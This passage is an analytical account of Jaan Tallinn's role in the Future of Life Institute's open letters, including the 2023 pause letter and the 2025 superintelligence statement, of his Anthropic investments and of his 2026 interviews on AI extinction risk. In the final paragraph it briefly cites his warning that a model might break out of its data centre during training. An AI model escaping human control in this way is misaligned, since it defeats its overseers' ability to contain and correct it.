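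Kahn also calls Tallinn an early backer of OpenAI. This claim needs support from another source, because Kahn mistakenly writes in the same article that Tallinn began worrying about AI when he invested in DeepMind. Yudkowsky had already convinced him of the risk in 2009.

FLI's documents on the conference and the grants do not link either one to OpenAI's creation, and neither do Tallinn's interviews of 2021 and 2026. FLI's annual report for 2015, published two months after OpenAI's launch, does not list OpenAI among the results of the conference. In March 2015, FLI's *Assorted Sunday Links #2* recommended a blog post by Altman on the risks of machine intelligence but did not mention plans for a laboratory. Musk and Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, were both in Puerto Rico for the conference, but that does not show that they discussed creating OpenAI there.

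Tallinn connects the arrival of OpenAI, and later of Anthropic and xAI, with the failure of Hassabis's plan to use a lead in AI to work on safety. He said on Hsu's podcast in 2026 that people and ideas move between these companies, so none of them gets very far ahead. A company that slowed down by itself would drop out of the race.

Musk founded or co-founded two of the three rivals on Tallinn's list. Tallinn led the first investment round in the third, Anthropic, but chose not to join its board because he thought it would conflict with his work at FLI.

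## The later open letters and Tallinn's verdict on the institute

FLI's 2015 letter did not call for a change in the pace of AI development, but by 2023 the institute wanted to slow it down. Chace, summarising an April 2023 conversation with Tallinn, says FLI had moved from calling for debate to calling for an immediate pause.

### How FLI came to write the pause letter

Tallinn described the letter's origins in the interview that Labenz released on 13 April 2023, when the laboratories might still have agreed to it. He remembered a routine FLI catch-up call on 21 March, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The participants had noticed how many others were worried. In the *New York Times*, the columnist Ezra Klein had compared AI development to summoning minds, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari was warning about machines that had mastered language. Some people inside the laboratories expressed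 similar concerns only in private.

FLI thought an open letter could turn these separate worries into "common knowledge". Tallinn meant that worried people would know that others were worried too, and that those others also knew this. Someone who privately considers the race reckless may keep quiet for fear of being alone, and a public list of names weakens that fear.

The letter's second purpose was to respond to the heads of the laboratories, who often said they would need to coordinate and be careful at some point but never said when. Tallinn told Labenz that FLI's answer was "how about now?"

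FLI wrote the letter in a hurry. Tallinn thought several more weeks would have made it much better, but he and his colleagues preferred to publish something that felt good enough. By his account, tens of thousands of people signed in the first few days, which caused technical problems.

His date is hard to reconcile with FLI's. Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024) and FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) both give 22 March as the day the letter came out. If Tallinn's date is also right, FLI produced the letter in about a day, yet he recalls several drafts. He was speaking only three weeks later, so his date is unlikely to be far off. FLI may have dated the letter from when it started collecting signatures.

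He was less accurate about FLI's earlier letters, which he said had attracted about a thousand signatures or fewer. FLI counted more than 11,000 for the 2015 letter. The pause letter had more than 30,000 by September 2023, about three times as many as the 2015 letter rather than the thirty times implied by Tallinn's figures.

### Why six months

Tallinn did not think six months would make the next generation of AI safe. He told Labenz that each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training carried a 1% to 50% risk of killing everyone. He used the geometric mean, about 7%, as a single figure. He expected room for five or six more such increases, after which humanity would be "more likely dead than not".

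The 7% figure does not support that conclusion. The chance of surviving six steps at 7% each is 0.93 to the sixth power, or about 65%, which leaves a 35% risk of extinction. The cumulative risk would pass 50% only at the tenth step. For it to reach 50% in six steps, each step would need a risk of about 11%, which is still well within his range.

Tallinn hoped people would use the six months to get used to machines that could pass for human in conversation, while researchers studied how existing models work and developed tests for dangerous abilities. When Labenz asked what would make him comfortable with training a successor to GPT-4, he said the risk need not be zero, since a comet might hit the planet anyway, but he named no threshold.

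His main reason for choosing six months was political. The number went in and out of drafts until one argument settled the matter. If the laboratories agreed to a short pause, everyone would be more confident that pausing was possible. If they refused, that would be more telling than refusing to stop indefinitely, because nobody could say FLI had asked for too much.

Speaking to Hsu three years later, he again recalled an internal debate, but this time said that part of the reason for the deadline was to make it "very legible" that no pause was feasible without government intervention.

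The two explanations are compatible. The 2026 version keeps the second half of the 2023 argument, about what a refusal would reveal, and adds a conclusion about governments. The letter's signatories had already drawn a milder form of that conclusion when they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. But the later version leaves out the hope Tallinn had in April 2023, when he thought the letter might still bring about a pause, with "double digit uncertainties both ways". By 2026 he knew it had not, and he described the failure almost as if he had planned it.

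The refusal was also weaker evidence than he suggests. It showed that the leading companies would not stop when FLI asked, but not that they could never reach an agreement among themselves.

### Criticism of the letter

Some critics objected to things FLI had not asked for. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, FLI explained that it wanted to pause only the training of models larger than GPT-4, not halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. Tallinn thought only OpenAI, Google with DeepMind, and Anthropic were in the first tier of such work.

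Others asked what would stop China from overtaking the United States. Tallinn replied that the American laboratories were racing mainly against one another, and that the Chinese authorities were less willing to let companies release systems they could not control. He accepted that, over two years or more, a pause would depend on international agreements. In 2026 he still believed China might cooperate, because its officials said reasonable things, but he admitted he could not tell what they really intended.

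A reporter for Semafor doubted that any government could enforce a limit, since a laptop might soon be enough to build something lethal. Tallinn answered this objection in the Labenz interview by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Enriching uranium takes a lot of energy and is hard to hide, so it is much easier to control than the spread of enriched material. Likewise, training a leading model requires a large data centre, while anyone can copy the finished model. He therefore wanted governments to control training. He conceded that cheaper chips would gradually put dangerous training within reach of more groups, and guessed that about a dozen could train a GPT-5-class model within two years.

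Labenz raised the complaint that there was little point in pausing because FLI offered no route to safety. Tallinn compared humanity to a cancer patient with a bad prognosis who could still hope for an excellent life after a cure. This comparison is a reason to look for a route to safety, but it does not identify one.

People more alarmed than FLI found the letter too weak. Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that pausing for six months was not enough. About nine months after the letter, Joep Meindertsma of the campaign group PauseAI told the podcast Clearer Thinking that his group was not necessarily asking for a six-month pause.

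*We're not ready*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised a more awkward objection. It agreed that the world was unprepared even for early versions of catastrophically dangerous models, but warned that campaigning for a pause now might produce only a partial one, with regulators stopping work in some countries and not in others. Tallinn's own view that a company which slows down alone drops out of the race lends this some support, since the same could be true of a country.

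No leading laboratory paused. Tallinn remembered, without being sure of the source, that Sam Altman of OpenAI had appreciated the spirit of the letter but qualified his approval. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, welcomed the discussion and said government would have to act. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that companies were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had never expected the letter to stop them.

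FLI credits the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. Tallinn has been more cautious. When he returned to Hsu's podcast, Manifold, in spring 2024, he said that politicians who understood the problem had become much easier to find, and he credited ChatGPT and GPT-4. He expected new models to keep using up some of civilisation's remaining time while making people more determined to act. The letter came out only days after GPT-4, so their effects on public opinion are difficult to separate.

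### The superintelligence statement

FLI's next major call for restraint, its superintelligence statement of October 2025, sought a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was scientific consensus that it would be safe and strong public support for building it. Tallinn summarised it to Hsu as a demand for wide "buy-in" from society and scientists before anyone rushed to build a system that people would probably lose control of.

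The 2023 letter set a technical limit, GPT-4, and a minimum period of six months. When the six months ended, FLI could only publish statements from well-known signatories, including Tallinn, in its *Six Month Pause Expiry Press Release with Signatories* (2023). The 2025 statement replaced the deadline with two conditions, so it cannot expire in the same way.

The superintelligence threshold is harder to apply to a particular model than the GPT-4 one. A regulator can compare a planned training run with GPT-4's, but nobody can be sure beforehand that a run will produce superintelligence, and a company can always say that its next model will fall short. Tallinn's summary partly allows for this by including "potential" superintelligence. He did not tell Hsu who should decide when scientists agreed or how much public support would be enough.

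He also said that FLI had taken part in several open letters but initiated only these two. He left out the 2015 letter, perhaps because Hsu had asked him about pausing.

### Tallinn's assessment in 2026

Tallinn recorded his most recent long interview with Hsu in late April 2026, and Manifold released it on 21 May as *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk* (2026). In it he comes closest to giving a verdict on FLI, though he did not set out to assess the institute.

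Tallinn said the 2023 pause "didn't happen", and he did not dispute Hsu's remark that neither call had succeeded. He said his strategy for a while had been to talk to legislators, partly through FLI, in the hope of getting AI regulated as other industries are. He said this effort "really hasn't gone far with this US administration", a judgment that covers his own lobbying as well as FLI's, but only with one government.

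He was therefore turning towards public demand for rules, which would make it easier for politicians to act. The difficulty, he thought, was that people in the West disliked AI but didn't think about it much. They would call it bad if asked about it, but would not mention it when asked what was bad in general. He thought that was beginning to change.

Some campaigners would rather talk about jobs, which voters already worry about, and hope that the resulting rules also reduce the risk of extinction. Tallinn disagreed. While accepting that the other problems were real, he wanted people to say what they were actually afraid of, because solving those problems would not necessarily prevent extinction. He told CogX, a technology festival, that if AI might kill everyone, everyone should have a say in whether to take the risk.

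He had already changed course once since the pause letter. In 2024 he told Manifold that he was moving from supporting safety research to "more direct action", and listed six priorities:

- certified data centres for training the most advanced models
- limits on how fast AI can run
- liability laws that place responsibility where it is easiest to fix a problem
- labels on AI output
- committees with a power of veto
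- global off switches

Most of these would need legislation or international agreement, so the lack of progress in Washington affected much more than the pause.

His doubts about research concern the whole field of AI safety. In 2024 he called safety work "a double-edged sword", because developers quickly use a better understanding of AI to make it more capable. Two years later he told an interviewer on Hsu's podcast that "sign uncertainties are everywhere", meaning that one can be fairly sure of having an effect but much less sure that it will be good. He did not apply these doubts to FLI's grants, though they could apply to any that paid for technical work.

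Tallinn was not criticizing FLI either when he said that the coalition should be broader. He said the people who first worried about AI had been drawn to an abstract problem and tended not to be typical of the public. He thought a wider mix would be more useful now that the task was to help society through the coming years. FLI's petitions had already reached well beyond that group, though signing a petition takes much less effort than joining a campaign.

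Some of his hope in April came from the companies. Anthropic had held back its most capable model, Claude Mythos. He called this decision the first serious counterexample to his belief that companies would not regulate themselves. He was also encouraged that Hassabis and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called at Davos in January for some kind of slowdown.

### Investor and campaigner

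Tallinn's harshest judgment is about his investments. "Plan A failed," he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (28 April 2023). Plan A was to invest in AI companies and steer them towards safety from within. He had invested more than $100 million in over a hundred start-ups, hoping to "displace money that doesn't care".

Tallinn was disappointed that Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded did not sign FLI's letter, and complained that people who were worried in private avoided acting on their concerns in public. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company has a policy of not signing petitions.

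The same article suggests that Tallinn was not an early backer of OpenAI. He offered to support its safety research and regularly met Amodei and others there, but according to Semafor he ultimately put no money into it. Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving to start a new company, and went on to lead Anthropic's $124 million Series A round in 2021. Even then he had mixed feelings. He was glad to see a laboratory focused on safety, but "on the other hand, this is proliferation".

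Tallinn thought a seat on Anthropic's board would conflict with his work at FLI, so he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI then working at Open Philanthropy, as someone who would represent his concerns. In April 2023 Tallinn was still a board observer, which limited what he could say. When Labenz asked about a leaked plan for Anthropic to raise about $5 billion and build a much larger model, Tallinn said he could not comment on whether it was accurate, but that if it was, it was strong evidence of a race "that is going to get us killed".

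In 2024 he repeated to Manifold his usual defence of these investments, that small stakes give him a voice without speeding the companies up. Leading Anthropic's first big round fits poorly with that. The defence also depends on whether other investors would have supplied the money without him. If they would have, he gained some influence while doing little harm, but otherwise he helped add another competitor to the race that FLI later asked to stop.

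Tallinn's influence at Anthropic has also shrunk. He told Hsu that by 2026 the company's board had grown, each stakeholder had less of a say, and events moved too fast to follow from outside the San Francisco area. He had played no direct part in the decision to hold back Mythos.

His stake in Anthropic is now worth about $18 billion, according to *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (Faisal, 2026). Tallinn has quoted Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to explain something to a man whose job depends on not understanding it. A critic could apply this to Tallinn's own praise of Anthropic, which he described to Semafor as "way more safety conscious" than any other laboratory he had seen. But in the same interview he said he was not sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be doing such dangerous work, and he has kept calling for a halt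 to the training that the company's growth depends on. A halt could also protect companies that already have strong models from new competitors, so it is unclear whether it would help or hurt him financially.

### The BBC interview of December 2026

Tallinn went further in an interview with the BBC programme *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*, which other outlets began reporting on 5 December 2026. He called for a moratorium on further training of AI models, warning that they might start to improve themselves without human help. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, quotes him as saying of training, "that process needs to stop". Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) adds that people could keep using existing models while preparing to take the next steps more carefully.

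The reports differ on how certain he was. Daily Baltic reports that he warned humanity could face extinction in the coming years if AI escapes human control. Son Dakika's *Ünlü milyarderden yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026), a Turkish article credited to the BBC, reports that he said humanity will die out within a few years unless people act. The Turkish version would go beyond what he said in April, when he avoided giving a probability for the world as it is and said only that humanity would be "probably like 80%" doomed if he gave up working on the problem altogether.

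A moratorium on all further training would avoid one weakness of his earlier proposals, because it would not depend on choosing the right limit. In 2023 he told Semafor that the best thing governments could do was cap the computing power used to train new models. According to Dina, Anthropic has now said that most of its 2026 Claude models used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training, so a cap at that level would have allowed most of them.

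Tallinn told the BBC that governments were more aware of the risks but had done little about them. He did see some progress, according to The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026), such as the Trump administration's decision to block the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. In April, he had said that work on regulation with the same administration had not gone far. But blocking a model's release does not stop a company from training it, and Tallinn had told Manifold in 2024 that nobody could guarantee a model would not break out of its data centre during training.
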